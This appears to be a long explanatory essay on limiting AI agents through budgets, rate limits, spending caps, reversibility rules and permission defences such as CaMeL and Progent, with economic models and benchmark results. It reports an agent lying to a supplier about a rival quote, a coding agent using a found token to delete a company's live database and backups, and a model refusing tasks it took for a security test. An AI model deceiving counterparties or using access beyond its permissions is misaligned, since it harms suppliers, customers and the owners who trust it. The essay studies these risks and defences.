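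A trading error at Citigroup in London in 2022 shows how much difference a hard limit makes. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The trader also saw warnings about the order's size but could override them, as Better Regulation notes, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which acted as an accidental rate limit, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order.

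The American rule also changed which trading strategies were profitable. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* finds that the new checks delayed orders slightly, which drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. Traders who post prices for others to accept then had more time to update them when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders, and it became easier to buy and sell shares. This is unusually direct evidence that a common cap can remove a strategy by making it unprofitable, although the effect here came from the delay rather than the limits themselves.

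### Aggression that needs volume

Flooding a competitor with messages depends on volume, so a rate limit works well against it. At 50 emails an hour, an agent would need almost six weeks to send 50,000.

Buying up a rival's supplies takes money and speed. If a wholesaler has $3,000 of soda, an agent with a $50 bucket that refills at $10 an hour needs more than 12 days to buy it all, and the wholesaler can restock in that time. Twenty agents with separate buckets could do it in ten hours. With the common bucket described above, they would need almost three days.

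A spending budget may miss predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until a rival gives up. Suppose an agent buys 300 cans a day at $1 each and sells them for 80 cents. It spends $300 a day on stock, the same as an honest agent with the same sales, and loses $60. To stop this, the owner has to limit accumulated losses. A $600 limit would end the campaign after ten days, but it could also end an honest promotion.

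Lying takes almost no resources. Claude Opus 5.5 passed off an invented soda price as real with a single email. No plausible limit on emails would prevent that, and a spending budget can make the lie more valuable.

Suppose a machine can sell 290 cans a day at $2.50 each. Without a budget, an honest agent that pays $1.35 a can makes $333.50 a day and a lying agent that pays $1.00 makes $435, so the lie is worth $101.50. If both agents can spend only $290 a day on stock, the honest agent can afford only 214 cans and makes $246.10. The liar can still afford all 290 and makes $435, so the lie is worth $188.90. An owner who kept the more profitable agent would choose the liar in both cases, but the budget makes it easier for a less skilled liar to beat an honest agent.

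Some actions can also do harm even if they happen only once. Malhotra's agents can switch a software test back on, because a mistake there causes a visible failure, but they can't switch one off, because every check might then pass while a serious bug goes unnoticed. Limiting agents to switching off one test per day would still allow that bug through.

### When a cap raises total spending

Capping what each competitor may spend can increase their total spending, as Che and Gale show in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). In their model, two lobbyists compete for a political prize, such as a government contract. The one who spends more wins, and neither gets their money back. Economists call this an *all-pay auction*, and it also describes two firms whose agents spend money on pitches for the same customer.

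Let the prize be worth $v_1 = 10$ to the stronger side and $v_2 = 4$ to the weaker. The weaker side will never spend more than 4, and it knows the stronger side can afford to outspend it. In equilibrium it spends nothing 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 4 at random, for an average of 0.8. The stronger side always picks a random amount between 0 and 4, for an average of 2. Expected total spending is

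$$\frac{v_2(v_1+v_2)}{2v_1} = \frac{4 \times 14}{20} = 2.8.$$

If each side's spending is capped at 1.9, the stronger side can no longer outspend a rival that spends the full amount. When both spend 1.9, a coin toss decides the winner. A 50% chance of winning the prize is worth 2 to the weaker side, slightly more than the 1.9 it spends, so the weaker side always competes. Both sides therefore spend 1.9, and total spending rises to 3.8.

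| Cap on each side | Expected total spending | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% |

With these two prizes, only caps between 1.4 and 2 raise the total. Any cap below 2 also makes the prize more likely to go to the side that values it less. If the spending is pure waste, the two sides' combined gain falls from 6.0 without a cap to 3.2 with a cap of 1.9. Che and Gale say this may be acceptable when private values are a poor guide to the public interest, such as when a company competes against a large, loosely organised group of consumers.

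More competitors widen the range of caps that backfire. Suppose a third side values the prize at 3.9. Without a cap, only the two strongest sides spend anything. A cap of 1.2 would reduce their total spending to 2.4, but it also makes it worthwhile for the third side to enter, which brings the total to 3.6.

Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, object that real caps are rarely so rigid. After the 1999 Israeli election, for example, the winner's party paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance law. American baseball and basketball teams that exceed the salary cap pay a tax on the excess. If both sides can exceed a cap at the same extra cost, the side willing to bear the greater total cost still wins. Each side's chance of winning and the expected total cost of 2.8 stay the same. But some of that money now goes on fines or less efficient methods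 instead of the contest itself, so a cap of this kind reduces lobbying and the paradox disappears.

In a reply, Che and Gale (2006) accept that a simple fine has no effect on total cost, but show that a flexible cap can still raise it by narrowing the gap between unequal competitors. Suppose both sides value the prize at 4, but one raises money so easily that a dollar's worth of influence costs it 50 cents. Their formula gives an expected total cost of 2. If a cap on donations makes that side use a method that costs 75 cents, and doesn't affect its rival, the total rises to 3. The weaker side now has a better chance, so it competes harder.

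The paradox is narrower in other models. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the total expected before anyone knows how much the prize is worth to each side. In Pastine and Pastine (2009), where the politician has a policy preference, introducing a cap can increase spending if the politician mildly favours the weaker side's policy, but tightening a cap that already binds always reduces it.

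Che and Gale's original model assumes a rigid cap, like a software limit that agents can't exceed. If agents find ways around the limit at a cost, Kaplan and Wettstein's version fits better. Strong enforcement therefore makes the paradox more likely when competitors are unequal and the cap falls in the wrong range, though a cap needs strong enforcement for other reasons.

With a cap of 1.9, an agent that spends any less than its rival is certain to lose, so selection by results favours agents that always spend up to the limit. Once they all do, they tie on spending and something else has to decide the contest. Che and Gale use a coin toss, but a real customer might choose the firm whose agent makes the most impressive claims. A false claim that settles the tie would then be worth 5 to the stronger side and 2 to the weaker, and no spending budget would stop an agent from making it.

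## Requiring actions to be reversible

Budgets and rate limits cap how much damage an agent can do before somebody notices. A reversibility requirement lets that person undo the damage. The agent must get human approval before taking any action that can't be undone. Whether the requirement also stops selection from rewarding aggression depends on how the principal scores the agents.

### What "reversible" has to specify

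Railway, a cloud hosting company, lets customers undo the deletion of a stored database from its dashboard. A full description of that promise covers what is restored, with how much effort, within what time and for whom. The customer who owns the database can restore its data within 48 hours by clicking a link in an email, but can't recover any sales lost in the meantime.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A complete log of an agent's changes is therefore no help if a customer has already relied on one of them. Waghmare and Sufi also sort 536 tools that agents use into five classes:

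| Effect of the tool | Number of tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 333 | Act |
| Exactly restorable | 31 | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a bounded cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something are labeled irreversible, but these labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi, also with AI help, rated 148 of the tools, agreeing with the draft on 75 and judging 67 less reversible and six more reversible. The draft may well overstate how reversible the tools are.

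### Two early versions

Researchers first tried to have agents learn which actions they could undo. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. They define how reversible an action $a$ is in state $s$ as

$$\varphi_K(s,a) = \sup_\pi \Pr{}_\pi\left(s \in \{s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+K}\} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right).$$

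An action's reversibility is the best chance that any policy $\pi$ (a way of choosing later actions) has of returning to state $s$ within $K$ steps. The definition specifies what the agent must restore and how quickly, but not who bears the burden of restoring it.

Calculating this number is usually hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two moments came first. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a dropped glass, which is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back, so either of two sightings is equally likely to have come first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably irreversible.

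One version of the method penalized the agent for irreversible moves, and the other blocked them and made the agent choose again. In a simulated field where footsteps spoil the grass, an agent with the block never stepped on it during training, though it learned more slowly. In a pole-balancing game, even an agent that moved at random lasted the full 50,000 steps with a well-tuned block, compared with 2,801 for the best standard learner.

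Blocking works less well in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels need an irreversible push, so a perfect block would make them unsolvable. The agent that was only penalised for irreversible actions solved nearly all of the levels. Some pushes are also hard to recognise as reversible, including one that takes 17 actions to undo. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for its fixed time window, which can miss long return paths, and for applying a single threshold to every situation.

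Learning from experience also requires examples of things going wrong. Mistakes with simulated grass do no real damage, but a company can't delete its customer records a few hundred times to teach an agent that the deletion is permanent.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that a language-model agent should act first and the user should be able to undo the result, because people find it easier to check what an action did than to read the code beforehand. GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In *reversal*, a language model writes a second command that cancels the first, and GoEX can test the pair on a small copy of the database or files. In *versioning*, GoEX keeps the old version of a file, or leaves a database change provisional until the user accepts it. Versioning gives firmer guarantees, but runs more slowly and can make other users wait.

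When GoEX uses a service for the first time, it lets the model's undo command fail once and records the failure for next time. Even one failure could mean losing something important. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, Patil and colleagues restrict permissions instead, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

### The main techniques

The most direct way to make an action reversible is to take a snapshot first. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that copies a file or database before any action that could destroy it. Another technique is to keep a log of actions so that they can be undone. According to *POLAR* (2026), the STRATUS system keeps a stack of everything its agents have done, and a separate undo agent reverses those actions, starting with the most recent.

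Restoring a snapshot can destroy work that somebody did afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer edit a file after an agent had edited it, then restored the copy the agent started from. The second writer's edit disappeared every time. Merging the versions saved that edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

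A restored agent may also forget what it has already done and pay the same bill twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

Delaying the change avoids this problem. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how the company marks a database for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. If nobody cancels, it destroys the data. Somebody still has to read the email, but they have two days to act instead of a few seconds.

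Escrow does the same for payments. A third party holds the money and releases it to the seller once the goods arrive. Escrow could have saved Claude Opus 4.8 from losing money to wholesalers that never delivered. It would have helped less with the worthless "membership" the model bought, because the fraudster could have delivered a membership card.

Sometimes nobody can restore the old state, but a further action can make up for most of the change, as when a shop refunds a purchase. Database engineers call this a *compensating action*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces its use to Sagas, a method that splits a long job into small steps and gives each a compensating action. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with delay. Their example is an agent that books a holiday:

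1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix lets these go through immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee.
2. The agent writes a confirmation email. Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. If every booking succeeds, Atomix sends the email.
4. If one fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email.

Actions that can't be made reversible need approval. Malhotra proposes an "undo test", which checks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If the agent can't undo the action, or a mistake would be too harmful, the action must require a second key held by someone else. For example, an agent can switch a new software feature on and off for a company's own staff, but only someone with a separate key can release it to customers.

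### How well current systems work

Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens to an email when the job it belongs to fails. In 500 such cases per method, the email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Compensating actions only | 80% |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 40% |
| Atomix | 0% |
| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 60% |

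Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't score zero by blocking everything. Two other methods that held emails back also scored zero. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the tools.

In simulated customer service tasks where 30 percent of tool calls were made to fail, Atomix finished 57 percent of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives finished between 0 and 7 percent. Returning to a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53 percent, so Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is in handling actions that can't be undone.

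*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back a whole task's effects and checks them together. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon stopped all 45 risky test workflows before any harm became permanent, compared with 14 for stand-ins that imitated existing defences. It undid local changes in about four milliseconds.

Few agents have a way to reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes.

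### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that when asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

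Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour undo. But according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a login token on the user's computer and sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. The token gave access to the whole account. The request also made the backups look unavailable.

Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. It now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion, however the request arrives, and also delays the deletion of backups.

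An owner couldn't have counted on that recovery. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong database through the same interface. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The company's documentation had also said so.

The recovery did not undo everything either. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers, who got their records back but could not recover the lost working time.

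### When to hold an action for review

Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody had attacked the agent. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one. An owner therefore needs a way to decide which actions should require approval.

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is bad, $H$ the harm that would remain after any undo, and $c$ the cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time. The owner should hold the action when

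$$pH > c.$$

Suppose an action has a 0.5 percent chance of causing $20,000 of unrecoverable harm, and a review costs $40. The expected harm is 0.005 × $20,000 = $100, which is more than the review costs, so the owner should hold the action for review. If a reliable backup would recover 90 percent of the loss, the unrecoverable harm falls to $2,000 and the expected harm to $10, so the agent can go ahead without review. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that actions whose effects are harder to repair justify more evidence and independent review beforehand.

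The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every bad action. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents only $50 of expected harm, which barely justifies the $40 review. If the reviewer catches fewer than 40 percent, the review costs more than the harm it prevents, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day could easily fall below that rate.

Small probabilities are also hard to measure. An owner who has watched 100 similar actions go well still can't rule out a failure rate of about 3 percent, which would make the expected harm $600. Selecting agents by their results can make an old estimate too low. If 0.1 percent of such actions were bad among all the candidates, the expected harm was $20 and review looked wasteful. But if the bad action improves an agent's results, it will be more common among the agents the owner keeps.

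The owner may also leave out other people's losses. If a rival would bear $19,000 of the $20,000, an owner who counts only the remaining $1,000 calculates an expected harm of $5 and allows the action.

### What an undo can miss

Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing an action, but the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat intentional disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message. A company can limit the damage from a leaked password by replacing it, but has no similar remedy once a competitor has read its customer list.

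Checking each action separately can miss a leak. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads error logs containing a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to the engineers' chat channel. Each step is routine, but Cordon can catch the leak because it holds the message in its outbox and checks what went into the message.

Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. An agent that works alone and can undo each of ten actions exactly can undo all ten by working backwards, but if each action costs $100 to undo, undoing all ten costs $1,000. The chance to undo an action can also expire. Suppose an agent deletes a database on Monday, while a backup still exists, and deletes the backup on Thursday. Each deletion is reversible for 48 hours, but by Sunday neither copy can be recovered.

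Reversing an action also doesn't reverse how other people reacted to it in the meantime. Suppose a shop owner's agent sells soda at a loss for two months, until the rival across the street closes. The owner can restore the old price in seconds, but that doesn't bring back the rival's lease or customers. The price cut may have been profitable because the rival's loss couldn't be reversed.

A reversibility rule can even give an agent a way to harm its rivals. An agent with access to refundable orders could reserve a wholesaler's entire stock before a holiday weekend, leave its rivals with empty machines, and cancel on Monday for a full refund. Every action would be allowed if the rule required only that the agent's principal can get its money back.

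Extending the test to cover effects on outsiders would help, but almost every price change affects a competitor, so a strict version would send ordinary business to a reviewer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving outsiders a way to challenge an agent's action without access to the company's own systems. A customer could use this to correct a false record, but a rival that has already closed would need compensation, which someone would have to fund.

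### Taking the gain out of the score

Suppose an agent invents a competing quote and saves $350 on soda, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. The owner later discovers the lie and repays the supplier. If the owner ranked the agents before making the repayment, the agent's ranking still reflects the extra $350. In the earlier notation, its result is still $q + d$, so selection rewards the lie as if the supplier had never been repaid.

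The owner has to subtract $d$ as well and wait until refunds and disputes have settled before choosing an agent. Even then, the subtraction may be too small. If the agent spent the $350 on more stock and earned another $100 from it, subtracting $350 leaves the $100 in its score. Discarding the whole run is simpler and safer.

Undiscovered lies remain a problem. Suppose ten equally skilled agents each tell a lie that earns $350, and the owner finds and reverses 80 percent of such lies. The chance that at least one agent keeps its gain is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent, and that agent will finish first. If each action is held until someone has checked it, there is nothing to subtract later, because a blocked action never earns money. But if the reviewer misses one lie in five, the chance is still 89 percent.

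Mohammadi and colleagues build part of the correction into their scoring by counting a task as a clean success only if the final state contains no stray effects, duplicates or failed attempts to undo something. Choosing agents by this score therefore doesn't reward finishing a job but leaving such problems in the database. An agent that sent a false quote would still get full marks, because the quote causes no such problems there.

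## How tight a cap should be and how much useful work it costs

A shop owner who caps the size of an agent's orders has to choose a number. The agent will buy more than the shop can sell if the cap is too high, and the shelves will be empty on the busiest days if it is too low. Economists call this problem *optimal delegation*. It arises when an agent knows more than its principal about the right decision but is biased in one direction, and the principal can limit the agent's choices but can't correct the bias through pay.

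Bengt Holmström set out the problem in the 1970s. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved a version close to the one below. In 2008, Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed under what conditions the best restriction is an unbroken range of decisions, such as everything up to a ceiling.

### The best ceiling

Let $s$ be the right size for today's order, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows $s$ but the owner doesn't. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Without a cap, the agent orders $s + b$, where $b$ is its bias towards ordering too much, so the loss is $b^2$ every day.

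Under a ceiling $c$, the agent orders $s + b$ if it can and $c$ if it can't. The ceiling therefore binds whenever $s$ is above $c - b$, and the expected loss is

$$L(c) = (c-b)\,b^2 + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-s)^2\,ds = (c-b)\,b^2 + \frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

Raising the ceiling slightly changes this loss at the rate $b^2 - (1-c)^2$, which is zero when $c = 1 - b$. Substituting that value gives

$$L(1-b) = b^2 - \frac{4b^3}{3}.$$

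With a bias of 0.2, the best ceiling is 0.8, and it cuts the loss from 0.04 to about 0.029. On days when the right order is between 0.6 and 0.8, the ceiling lowers an order that would have been too large. When the right order is above 0.8, which happens on one day in five, the ceiling keeps the agent from ordering enough.

Even the best cap blocks some useful work. A ceiling of 1 would never block a justified order, but the loss would rise to about 0.035. A ceiling of 0.6 is too tight to help, because it gives a loss of 0.04, exactly the same as no ceiling. Anything lower is worse than having no ceiling.

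These formulas hold for biases up to one half. An agent with a larger bias would hit the best ceiling every day, so the owner could do just as well by ordering 0.5 daily without consulting it.

### How selection changes the ceiling

Now suppose the owner tests $n$ agents, whose biases are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.4, and keeps the one with the highest sales. If larger orders always sell a little more and the agents are otherwise alike, the most biased agent sells the most. Its expected bias is $0.4n/(n+1)$.

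| Candidates | Winner's expected bias | Best ceiling | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best ceiling | Days the cap blocks part of a justified order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.130 | 0.067 | 36% |

Stronger selection calls for a tighter cap, which blocks more useful work. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's bias approaches 0.4 and the best ceiling approaches 0.6.

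The table treats the winner's bias as known. An owner who knows only how the biases are distributed should set the ceiling at $1 - \sqrt{E[b^2]}$, where $E[b^2]$ is the average of the winner's squared bias. That gives 0.77 for a single candidate and 0.638 for the best of nine. The uncertainty matters less after selection because the bias of the best of nine is usually close to the top of the range.

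An outdated cap still helps a lot. If the owner sets a cap of 0.8 for a typical agent and forgets to lower it after choosing the best of nine agents, the loss is 0.075, slightly above the lowest possible loss of 0.067 but far below the 0.130 without a cap.

Applying the cap during the tests also weakens selection for aggression. Without a cap, an agent with a bias of 0.36 orders 0.16 more on average than one with a bias of 0.2. Under a cap of 0.64, it orders only 0.058 more, so luck and skill are more likely to decide the winner. In real tests, skill may matter more than bias even without a cap. The most successful model in Vending-Bench's single-agent test had no observed lies. An owner should therefore find out how strongly the score rewards bias before tightening the cap to offset it.

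### What to count as a cost

A cap can lower an agent's results in three ways. It can block honest tasks, slow the work down with delays and requests for approval, and remove profit that the agent could only make through aggression. The cap is meant to remove that profit, so losing it should not count as lost capability. Zhou and Zhang suggest that tests of access control record wrongly refused plans, interruptions and running costs. Those measurements cover blocked work and lost time, but the lost profit from aggression needs a separate correction.

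In the ordering model, the raw score can be misleading. With a bias of 0.2, the agent orders 0.70 on average without a cap and 0.62 under the best cap. An owner who judged the agent by volume would see an 11 percent drop and might blame the cap for lost business, although the orders are now closer to the right size.

When measured from real accounts, the cost of a cap should likewise exclude profit the agent made dishonestly. Suppose an agent makes $10,000 in a year, including $350 from an invented quote like the one Claude Opus 5.5 used. The owner then replaces free-text negotiation with a structured quote tool, and the agent's annual profit falls to $9,400. Of that $600 drop, only $250 is lost honest profit. The other $350 is money the supplier keeps.

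The owner has to make this correction item by item, because an honest agent may earn less for unrelated reasons, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it fell for scams. If the aggression was low pricing, a regulator would also have to count what customers gained from it.

### CaMeL and the price of a fixed plan

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, provides the most direct measurements of how much useful work a defence blocks. Its harmless tasks don't reward aggression, so any drop in their completion rate caused by a defence is a loss of useful work.

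Researchers have often tested CaMeL, a strict defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. A planning model uses the user's request and descriptions of the tools to write a program containing every tool call the agent may make. A separate model with no tools processes emails, web pages and other outside material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each call against a security policy. An instruction hidden in an email may distort a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

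The agent also can't add a step when it discovers it needs one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In other cases, an assistant agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the program continued with the wrong data.

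They tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. These are the percentages of harmless tasks completed by four of the five models they tested:

| Model | AgentDojo version, no CaMeL | AgentDojo version, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 |
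| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 75.9 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 67.0 |

Fable 5's AgentDojo figures cover only 45 tasks. They leave out tasks that it refused, probably because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

Older or smaller models do badly under CaMeL. In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed about 30 percent of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 tasks completed, and *Kairos* (2026) reports fewer than half with GPT-4.1. The more capable models in the table generally lose less, perhaps because they foresee more of what might happen and write the program to handle it.

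Capability doesn't fully explain these losses, though. Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points on the maintenance tasks, while GPT-5.5 lost only 5. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL cut Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate on AgentDojo from 86.6 to 64.9 percent, but cut the smaller Haiku 4.5's only from 77.3 to 73.2 percent.

CaMeL's benefits also vary by model. On the divided AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of planted attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it reduced completed work by 13 points with no measurable gain in protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

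These figures are probably too low for a principal worried about the agent's own aggression. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they measured only the useful work lost by fixing the plan in advance. CaMeL's design assumes that the planning model can be trusted, so an aggressive planner could write an aggressive program. Stopping that program would also require security policies, which would block more work.

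One possible compromise is to plan in stages. Zhou and Zhang propose first giving an agent limited permission to explore, then having it look for a plan that stays within its existing authority. The agent would request more authority only if it found no such plan.

### Tight caps that cost little

In the ordering model, lowering the ceiling always blocks more justified orders. A more precise permission rule, however, can remove dangerous actions without blocking useful ones. Sharma and colleagues' results show how much this precision matters.

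The researchers built 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Each test checks whether a defence would allow a particular action at a particular point, even if no agent ever tried it. In one task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which rises from 1,100 to 1,200. The defence should allow a payment of 1,200 and refuse every other amount. CaMeL refused the wrong amounts the researchers tried, but it also refused the right one, probably because the figure depended on a document that an outsider could have altered.

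Sharma and colleagues then calculated the share of unneeded actions that each defence allowed, weighted so that an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as a harmless read. These results use Sonnet 5 as the model behind each defence:

| Defence | Unneeded actions allowed, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
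| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four defences are about equally tight, given the margins of error, but they reduce task completion by anywhere from 0 to 35 percentage points. With AC4A, for which a model writes one access policy per task, agents took slightly more unneeded actions than with Progent and completed far fewer tasks. Only auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action as it comes, is clearly looser.

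Sharma and colleagues also wrote a list of permitted actions using the correct answers. It allowed only 0.2 percent of the unneeded actions, weighted by harm, and 91 percent of the necessary ones. Nobody has the answers in advance in real work, but the result suggests that much of the lost useful work is due to badly fitted rules rather than tight ones.

A simple restriction can also preserve useful work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) re-examines AgentDojo's published runs with GPT-4o. With the benchmark's built-in tool filter, the agent completed 69.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 67.1 percent without a defence. A classifier that looked for planted instructions cut completion to 42.1 percent. Shi and colleagues found that the same tool filter blocked some useful work, so the amount it blocks may depend on the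 model that picks the tools.

### From short tests to long jobs

AgentDojo's tasks need fewer than four tool calls on average, so these figures may be a poor guide to jobs with hundreds of steps. A task can fail when a defence wrongly refuses a single necessary action. If the defence wrongly refuses 1 percent of necessary actions and the agent has no alternative, the agent finishes 96 percent of four-step tasks but only 13 percent of 200-step tasks.

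That calculation overestimates the loss for a capable agent, which can often find another permitted route. But a long job also brings more surprises, and no planner can write a branch for each one in advance, so the results for the strongest models under CaMeL probably understate how much useful work a fixed plan would lose on long, open-ended tasks. *Kairos* leaves CaMeL out of its open-ended tests for this reason.

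*Kairos* describes a system that holds back risky actions while the agent continues working. On open-ended tasks without an attack, the system hardly changed the completion rate, which was 53.3 percent without it and 51.7 percent with it. With planted attacks, the system lowered the rate from 55.5 to 37.1 percent. Later steps sometimes depended on an action that the system was still holding, and the agent lost more work with every hold.

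Strict defences also take longer to run and use more computing, though this usually costs less than people's time. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per task and Progent took 4.3. *AgentSys* reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on the benchmark and Progent used 2.60 million. An extra 22 seconds hardly matters in a job that lasts all day, but it could lose a sale in a fast market.

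### When users write the rules

A user could save time by settling permissions in advance instead of approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

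One group approved every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Approval requests | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
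| User, action by action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model, with doubtful cases referred to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustments, the people who wrote rules blocked a share of excess actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower than the share blocked by those who approved each action. They also blocked a smaller share than the model-assisted group, but that difference was less certain, as was the time they saved.

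The rules protected people poorly because most of them, 114 of 140, only told the assistant to ask, and participants then approved two-thirds of the excess actions it asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40 percent of the same excess actions. Yan can't explain the difference. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions, or perhaps the people who chose "ask" were more trusting to begin with.

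Only a "never" rule counts as a cap here, because "ask" still leaves the action available. Participants wrote 16 "never" rules, which blocked 31 excess actions and 11 of the 385 useful ones, or just under 3 percent. Only 10 of the 35 participants used "never" for private data. More could have, since none of the assigned tasks needed private data, but participants had to choose before they knew what the day would involve.

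The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. Some of the excess actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. People might be more careful with their own accounts, but they might also tire of approving requests over months of use. Each request under an "ask" rule took about nine seconds, so an agent that asked 400 times would use up an hour. A principal who delegates long jobs therefore can't rely on "ask" for most actions and needs a few rules that allow or forbid actions in advance.

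### When tighter control doesn't reduce harm

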